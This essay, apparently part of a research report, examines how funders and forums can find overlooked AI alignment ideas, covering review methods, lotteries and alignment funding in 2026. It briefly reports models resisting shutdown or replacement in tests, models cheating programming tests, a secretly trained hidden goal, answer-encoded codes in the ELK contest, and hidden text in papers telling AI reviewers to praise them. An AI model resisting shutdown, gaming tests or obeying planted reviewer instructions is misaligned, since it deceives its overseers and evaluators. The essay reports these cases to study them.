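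Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. A team at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful requests, found that a much simpler classifier did better, and gave the method lower priority. Other researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If the method simply recovered the concepts a model uses, the two sets of features should have matched much more closely. Late that year, the news outlet Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on how models work internally.

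Defenders answered that a dictionary, unlike a trained classifier, can reveal something nobody thought to look for. In one Anthropic experiment, teams had to discover a goal that their colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders helped, although searching the training data also worked. At the start of 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the method was a foundation for understanding models or one exploratory tool among several.

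Whether it counts as right therefore depends on the claim. It does find features that people can understand, and some of them affect a model's behaviour in the expected way. To be worth having for safety, it must also find problems that are missed by methods that need fewer resources, and the evidence on that is mixed. A funder checking old decisions against outcomes would probably have called it a success in mid-2024, but might have called it a disappointment in spring 2025.

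### Early warnings about AI

The concern behind the field was itself once overlooked. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

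Few people worked on that condition for the next 35 years. Yudkowsky helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the concern to a wide audience with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Most academics dismissed it until quite recently. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that academics had thought it "very fringe". In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

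Neither wide acceptance of a concern nor late citation of a paper shows that it is well founded. The early writers also made many separate claims, some of which have fared better than others.

| Early claim | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A machine with a badly stated purpose will pursue it anyway (Wiener, 1960) | Borne out many times on a small scale, as when models pass a programming test by cheating |
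| People will probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 (Good, 1965) | Wrong |
| It will probably contain vast artificial neural circuits (Good, 1965) | Today's leading systems are neural networks |
| Machines that design better machines will set off an intelligence explosion (Good, 1965) | Undecided, though AI systems now help to develop their successors |
| AI systems with goals will tend to protect themselves (Steve Omohundro, 2008) | Partly borne out: in 2025 some models resisted shutdown or replacement in tests |
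| A small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world (Yudkowsky, 2008) | Not so far; progress has taken huge amounts of computing power and several rival companies |

Another dispute, like the one over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is partly about what the early writers meant. Some critics say these writers expected AI to have great trouble understanding what people want, and point out that language models interpret vague requests well. Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI reply that they always expected a capable AI to understand human wishes, and that the difficulty was making it care about them.

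Good's mistaken date shows how an evaluator can go wrong by judging a set of claims as a whole. A reader in 2001 could have noted that the machine had not arrived and dismissed the question of control along with the forecast, though the evidence of the time gave no good reason for dismissing the question. But in 1965 nobody had a system on which to test a method of control, so most researchers could have done little about the warning. By the definition used here, the idea was probably not very neglected at first and became more neglected as AI improved. The central claim, that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale the early writers feared, remains a prediction.

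### Whether the forums favour one outlook

In 2019 Shah explained why he was reluctant to join discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. Most readers there shared assumptions that he did not. He first called these assumptions the MIRI viewpoint, then "viewpoint X" because the first label was inexact. Its holders tended to want every idea to connect by logical steps to a complete solution, and to prefer precision to methods that tolerate errors. Shah saw this viewpoint in the votes, choice of topics and comments. He expected many of its holders' criticisms to be of little use to him, but felt obliged to answer them.

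One participant encouraged him to keep posting so that his views would at least be available, and pointed out that many MIRI researchers no longer insisted on a complete solution. Others stayed quiet for more ordinary reasons. Public comments take time, and people expect them to be polished. Shah had once moved a discussion to private messages, and estimated that he and the other person reached an understanding about five times faster. When experts have reasons like these for not commenting, their silence is weak evidence about an idea's quality.

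The Alignment Forum's membership rules may reinforce a particular outlook. Transformer reports that prospective members must first earn the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A commenter in the 2019 discussion went through the member list and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

Several researchers described similar experiences during the argument over Hadfield-Menell's paper. Jan Kulveit recalled a post about what would follow if several alignment problems interacted strongly. Yudkowsky opened his reply by stating "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Habryka disliked the tone but thought the reply addressed the post's argument. Andrew Critch said that whenever he suggested something might help, readers objected that it would not be enough, though he had not claimed it would be. He also thought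 the site had become more welcoming in the previous two years, partly because readers can now vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from whether it is good.

By then, people on the other side were also complaining of neglect. In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued that most alignment researchers had drifted towards easy problems and away from the ones that matter. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised agreed that mathematical work was neglected, but called blanket dismissals of the mainstream silly. A commenter replied that practical work is valuable, but that so many people already do it that another researcher would contribute more by working on the foundations.

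These complaints are compatible, because a forum's most active commenters can favour theory while companies and funders favour experiments. In the AE Studio survey, respondents recruited almost entirely through LessWrong ranked theory last, which suggests that even the forum's wider readership no longer favoured theory by 2024. An author who gets no response on a forum may get one from a company's safety team, and vice versa.

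An author outside all these groups may need someone inside one to explain their ideas. An organiser of AI safety research programmes read a draft by Forrest Landry, a little-known researcher who claimed to have shown that advanced AI can't be made safe. The organiser found the prose ambiguous and the confidence off-putting, but could not dismiss some of the points. The organiser kept putting the matter off until a mutual contact, who also had doubts, encouraged them to start writing summaries for LessWrong. A public post appeared 16 months after the first reading. This work brought the argument to readers' attention, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

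### What LessWrong's annual review can detect

LessWrong has one regular procedure for reconsidering old ideas. Each December since 2019, its users have reviewed posts from the previous calendar year, so posts from 2023 came up at the end of 2024. Users nominate posts by voting for them, write reviews of those with enough support, and vote again. The site then features the top fifty or so.

The delay gives people time to find out whether they still use an idea, so the review can identify posts that were popular for a week and then forgotten. It can also raise the standing of a post that had a small but expert readership. Chan thinks typical commenters have less influence on the review than on ordinary votes. The review's results can also be used to settle prediction markets, and LessWrong has used such markets to estimate whether a new post will reach the top fifty. These markets could reward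 people for noticing a good post early.

But the review rarely finds a post that nobody read, because someone has to remember a post to nominate it. Most reviewers also belong to the community that voted the first time, so they may share its blind spots. A year can be too short to judge an idea, as the changing verdicts on sparse autoencoders show. The votes measure what readers found valuable, and nobody has to repeat an experiment or check a prediction before voting.

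No one has counted the ignored alignment proposals and recorded what became of them, and the four cases above can't replace such a count. Without running the full test described earlier, specialists could judge a random sample of old forum posts that got no reply, all from the same year. If they found no right idea in 300 posts, the share of such posts with one was probably below 1 per cent that year, since a share of 1 per cent would produce that result only about one time in 20. At an hour a post, the reading would take one specialist less than two months. For conceptual posts, the specialists would still have to rely on their own judgement, so the result would estimate how many ideas they now think are right.

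## How funders and researchers can divide their attention

Funders have to decide which proposals to read, test and pay for without knowing how many are right. Some of their methods mainly help them avoid wasting money on wrong ideas, and others mainly help them avoid missing right ones.

### Reading in stages

Many large funders look quickly at every application and then closely at a shortlist. AISI did this for its Alignment Project, asking only shortlisted applicants for a full application. It and its partners had £27 million for the project.

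Asking for a short application first also saves applicants time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a one-year fellowship for which 300 people each spend a day applying. Together they spend more working days on applications than the fellowship funds.

In the invented pool of 1,000 proposals, a reader with a good checklist passed 80 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, which left 8 right and 99 wrong. Suppose a colleague who is just as accurate, but judges on different grounds, now reads those 107:

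right proposals left = 8 × 0.8 = 6.4

wrong proposals left = 99 × 0.1 = 9.9

About 6 right proposals and 10 wrong ones remain, so the share of right proposals has risen from 7.5 to 39 per cent. At $20,000 a test, the funder could test them all for a little over $300,000. But it has missed nearly 4 of the 10 right proposals instead of 2.

The gain depends on the two readers making unrelated mistakes. If both reject every proposal that lacks a specific prediction and pass the rest, the colleague will pass all 107, because the first reader has already removed the others, and the share of right ideas will stay at 7.5 per cent. If the colleague repeats the first reader's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, about 7 right and 54 wrong proposals will remain, or 12 per cent right.

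A funder therefore gains more from a reader who asks a different question than from another careful reader of the same kind, and gains still more from new evidence. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects, after which they compete for $10 million. The judges can then look at what each team has done as well as what it promised. Bak-Coleman objects that the programme runs science like a startup accelerator and favours topics that industry prefers. Six months is also too short for some ideas to show results.

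### Drawing lots

The NeurIPS experiments suggested that reviewers can recognise poor work but struggle to rank the rest. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers only reject the poor applications, and winners are drawn at random from the rest.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants this way since 2022. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the roughly 60 per cent that pass go into the draw. SmartyGrants gives the overall funding rate as 27 per cent, so an application in the draw has a little under a 50 per cent chance of being funded.

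According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70 per cent. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent, and the share going to Black or Black British researchers from 2 to 3 per cent. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) also used data from two of the academy's fellowship schemes, and estimated the increase at about 500 applicants a year. (Emond works for the academy.) The academy's head told Times Higher Education in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants also accept the result more readily.

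This is fairly good evidence that a lottery attracts people who would not otherwise have applied. Nobody knows yet whether it leads to better research. The grants last up to two years, and the academy extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out. The extra applications also add to the fellows' reading, although one aim of the lottery was to reduce it.

Suppose the funder can afford to test 16 proposals. If it picks them by lottery from the 107 that passed the checklist, about 1.2 of them will be right on average, compared with about 6 if an independent reader chooses them. A lottery is therefore wasteful when another reader could add information, but it does just as well, and costs almost nothing, when that reader would only repeat the earlier opinion. A lottery also gives odd proposals the same chance as conventional ones, but only if they get past the reviewers who set the threshold.

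### When one supporter is enough

Averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. If two reviewers give one proposal 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6 and 6, the second has the higher average. The first may still be the better choice if only the reviewer who gave it a 9 knew enough to see its merit.

A *wild card* lets a reviewer put a proposal through even if the other reviewers disagree. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Villum Foundation in Denmark have used versions of it. The table shows what happens to the funder's pool if two independent readers use the checklist and the funder requires approval from both or from only one.

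| Rule | Right proposals passed | Wrong proposals passed | Right proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 8 | 99 | 2 |
| Both readers must approve | 6.4 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Either reader can approve | 9.6 | 188 | 0.4 |

Letting either reviewer approve a proposal alone catches most of the right ideas that would otherwise be missed, but it also lets in many more wrong ones. Funders usually limit this by giving each reviewer only one or two "wild cards", which are approvals that don't need the other reviewer's agreement. There is little evidence on whether wild-card projects turn out better than others.

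The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, the *S-Process*. Each evaluator, called a recommender, estimates how much good each extra dollar given to each applicant would do, then revises these estimates after discussing them with the others. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, makes similar estimates for how much to rely on each recommender. Software combines all these estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust. A recommender with a share of the budget can therefore support a project that the others would not fund.

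In 2025, 12 recommenders in three groups recommended $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund also let a simulated recommender, which averaged everyone's estimates, allocate a share of $3.58 million. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 had the support of only one group and got nothing from the simulated recommender. AI Safety Camp, for example, got $200,000 from one group and nothing from the others. Because the simulated recommender's share was small, getting nothing from it doesn't mean that most recommenders thought a project worthless. But if averages had decided everything, many of these projects would probably have received less or nothing.

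In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees to consider an application only if one of a group of trusted people first approves a small advance for it, called a speculation grant. A recommender can add an application that failed to get one, but rarely does, and over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. An application that nobody in the trusted group likes will therefore probably never reach the recommenders.

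Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the same process, has dropped this requirement. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains how its funders share costs. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. No funder or evaluator can veto another's choice. As a result, funders miss fewer good ideas, but nothing stops one of them from funding a harmful project by mistake.

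### Budgets for individual grantmakers

In *regranting*, a funder gives chosen people a budget and lets them make grants without a committee. These regrantors can act within days, and they may know of promising people who would never apply.

If a grantmaker on Lightcone Commons gives a project $10,000 and the next round funds that project, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantmaker's budget. Habryka encourages funders to give more to people whose earlier grants turned out well, and to repay part of any grant that nearly succeeded in the round. This encourages early support, but mostly rewards people for predicting what other evaluators will like. Someone who backs an idea that stays unpopular for ten years needs a patient funder.

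Speculation grants work in a similar way. Of the money recommended in 2025, $6.15 million had already gone out as speculation grants. Recipients had also received $0.59 million more than the recommenders later thought they should get. The recommenders and the people who made the speculation grants may have disagreed more often than this figure suggests, because it covers only organisations that got a recommendation.

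Regranting helps least when no grantmaker knows the author. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expects many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money, because the field is small. Open applications partly address this. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's managers predict that a meaningful share of their best grants will go to projects they would not have known to ask for. The guess is reasonable, but the fund has no results yet.

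### A prize for alignment ideas

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran a contest for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a model to answer honestly when it knows something that people can't check. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief blocks the camera with a picture of the diamond still in its place. A model trained on human answers might learn to report what is true, or to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of model give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favour the honest one.

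The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* set a fairly clear standard. Entrants could win at least $5,000 without solving the whole problem if they proposed a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described. A new and promising idea could win $50,000.

According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

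The entries also resembled one another more than ARC had expected. Sixteen people or teams won prizes for versions of one strategy, which rewards a model if its answers help another AI with some task. They hoped that true answers would be more useful than guesses at what people believe. A model could cheat by hiding a code in the wording of its answers, and the winners tried to prevent this. But ARC could still imagine a model hiding one in its claims about things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. As with perpetual motion machines, many people having the same idea did not show that it worked.

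The contest did not produce a solution, and the winning strategies did not include the approach to the problem that ARC later described. ARC wrote that this approach centred on formalising the presumption of independence, which roughly means working out how to estimate things sensibly by assuming they are unrelated until there is a reason not to.

The contest was also meant to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it may have done better at this. Hoagy Cunningham, one of the winners, led one of the two teams that published results on sparse autoencoders in language models in 2023. But several winners already worked in AI safety, and nobody knows what the others would have done without the prize.

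A contest reduces the risk that nobody reads an idea, because the organiser promises to read the entries. It helps only with ideas that answer the organiser's question, and the judges can still make mistakes. ARC admitted that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean a proposal lacked value.

A funder can also use a contest to look for its own errors. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

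### Paying for finished work

A funder can pay for results instead of guessing which proposals will succeed. ARC gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before its contest opened. Coefficient Giving paid the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

A prize protects the funder from paying for failures, but it shifts the risk to the authors. In the earlier example, a test costs $20,000, 1 per cent of proposals are right and a test detects 80 per cent of those. An author who pays for a test has a 0.8 per cent chance of winning, so the prize has to be $2.5 million for the author to break even on average. If all 1,000 authors tried, about 8 would win and the funder would pay about $20 million, which is what testing every proposal would have cost.

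Paying authors only after they produce results saves money only if they know better than the funder which of their ideas are good, so that those with bad ideas don't enter. Some authors certainly do know better. But overconfident authors will enter anyway, and an unknown author with a good idea and no savings can't afford to work unpaid until the results are in.

### Where alignment funding stands in late 2026

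The Long-Term Future Fund was for years one of the main places where an unknown person could ask for a small grant. It granted just under $35 million before its managers announced in August 2026 that it would close. Parikh says they decided to close it because they had other work that seemed more valuable, other funders had begun making similar grants, and some of the most exciting grants had created legal or reputational risks for the organisation that hosted the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, which launched at the same time.

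Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* confirms the closure and reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, won't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. This is sensible because Parikh attributes most of the old fund's record to the judgement of particular people.

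| Funder | Position in late 2026 | How an unknown author can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder of AI safety | Often no open route; it usually finds grantees itself |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Expected to give $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, some on other causes | Set deadlines; individuals need a charity to host them |
| Lightcone Commons | Has decided its first round, planned at about $20 million | Short application at any time; individuals welcome |
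| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start with; most grants under $150,000 | Application at any time |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Has funded 60 projects; thinks a similar round unlikely in 2026 | None at present |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Closing | None |

Some smaller schemes provide the resources an author needs to run a test. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its training service for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. The deadline for its latest call is 31 October.

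The Transformative AI Fund cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving, with much of the early spending going to the transition to advanced AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies going public, which Anthropic did in November. If money becomes plentiful, missing a right idea will matter more than wasting a grant, and funders will have a stronger case for letting one supporter approve a proposal.

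But the money could disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors, depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If that value collapsed, several funders with different tastes could run short of money at the same time.

### Reading the rejects

The checklist rejected 893 of the funder's proposals, 2 of which are right. To look for them, the funder could choose 100 of the rejects at random and read them closely. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the two is

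1 − (793 ÷ 893) × (792 ÷ 892) = 0.21

or about 21 per cent, and the reader still has to recognise a right idea when it turns up. For an even chance, the sample would need about 260 proposals. Finding nothing in 100 would also say little about the checklist. Even if it had rejected 25 right ideas, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

A second screen finds the right ideas among the rejects more efficiently than a random sample does. A colleague who is as accurate as the checklist reader, but judges independently, would pick out about 91 of the 893 rejects. There is a 96 per cent chance that these include at least one of the two right ideas. This method requires a quick look at all the rejects, then about as much close reading as the random sample.

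A funder trying to rescue good proposals should use a different screen, but two screens may both overlook the same kind of idea. To find out what its screens miss, a funder should sample at random.

Funders can also note why they rejected each proposal and what would change their minds. If the reason was that no current model could carry out the test, someone can look again when a new model comes out. Several premature discoveries became testable in this way. This recommendation is an untested judgement, but following it takes only one line per proposal.

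### AI as the first reader

A person needs 500 hours to read 1,000 proposals at half an hour each. An AI system can review them all in a day, as thoroughly at the end as at the start, and the funder can repeat the review when a better model appears. The system can also compare each proposal with earlier work in fields that the funder's staff don't know. AI review therefore helps most with proposals that nobody would otherwise have seen.

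Funders already use AI for parts of this work. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators AI tools, money to run them and a score from Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote the text. Evaluators can use these as they like. Lightcone Commons staff also read every application and rate it from one to five stars.

The main danger is that many funders will rely on the same model and so share its mistakes. Human ratings can have a similar effect. A commenter asked Habryka whether the staff's star ratings would steer money towards projects that fit their own criteria. An evaluator who sees the ratings before reading an application can no longer give a fully independent opinion, so evaluators could record their own verdict first.

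Authors can also tailor their proposals to AI reviewers. Lightcone Commons tells donors that few signs of a good grant are reliable and even fewer are hard to game. In 2025 the news organisation Nikkei found research papers with hidden text instructing AI reviewers to praise them. A funder can strip out hidden text, but it can't stop authors from revising a proposal until a model approves it. If such revision works for a fifth of the 990 wrong proposals, 277 wrong proposals pass instead of 99, and the share of passing proposals that are right falls from 7.5 to 2.8 per cent.

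No published trial shows how often an AI reader rejects a right alignment idea. Until one does, a cautious rule is to let AI raise a proposal's priority but not reject it without human review. If a funder can't pay people to review every proposal the AI would reject, it can have a model from a different company read the rejects and a person read a random sample of them. Asking a model specific questions, such as what the proposal predicts and which earlier work it overlooks, is probably safer than asking for a verdict, because a person can check the answers.

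### What an ignored author can do

Authors should apply to more than one funder, and apply again after a rejection. The two NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and the Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a grant fell behind partly because they applied less often. Authors should also use an AI search to check whether their idea already exists, since such searches have found forgotten solutions to Erdős's problems. Approaching specialists in other fields that could use the idea is also worthwhile, because many long-ignored papers found their readers in other fields. Authors shouldn't spend effort on elaborate prose, since anyone can now produce it.

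The advice on making an idea easy to check rests mostly on judgement, but it comes from people who have read many proposals. ARC asked its entrants to describe a method precisely enough that a reader could carry it out without wondering what they meant. Entrants with a broad idea could add one very specific version of it. ARC also suggested working through at least one concrete case to check that the method works as intended. It invited people to send a rough outline first, and said it would try to reply with something like "This might qualify but would need to be clearer and address issue X."

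Someone with an idea about training could write a one-page note with a link to code that runs on a small open model. They should ask a narrow question, such as whether the experiment measures the right thing. A busy specialist can answer that in two minutes, but may never answer a general request for feedback on the theory.

If the idea is purely conceptual, the author can still state the argument in numbered steps and say which one is most likely to fail. Even a short objection to one step is useful, as it was for several people Harms later funded.

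### Making time for unfamiliar work

Braun complains that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Researchers get even less credit for carefully reading other people's ambitious proposals. Paying them to do it may help. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money they direct, which would come to $400,000 if they directed all of a $20 million round. But this rewards evaluators for attracting donors' trust, and an evaluator with unusual tastes may attract less of it.

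Researchers can also divide the reading better. The EA Forum gets roughly 120 posts a week. If 60 researchers each picked two at random, about 37 per cent of the posts would have no reader, because others would have several. If an organiser assigned the posts instead, the same amount of reading would cover all of them. Once a competent reader had seen every post, a lack of replies would be some evidence about a post's merit, and a one-line reply such as "I read this and doubt the second step" would be stronger evidence.

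The theory of informational cascades supports forming an opinion of a post before looking at its votes or comments. How much time to set aside for this reading is a matter of judgement, since Kitcher's model suggests that some people should work away from the popular approaches but doesn't give a number of hours. An hour or two a week is a modest start, and choosing at least some of the posts at random keeps the reader from picking only familiar topics.

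Anyone who tries this should expect to find very few right ideas. If one post in 100 contains one, a researcher who reads two posts a week has about a one in three chance of going a year without seeing any.
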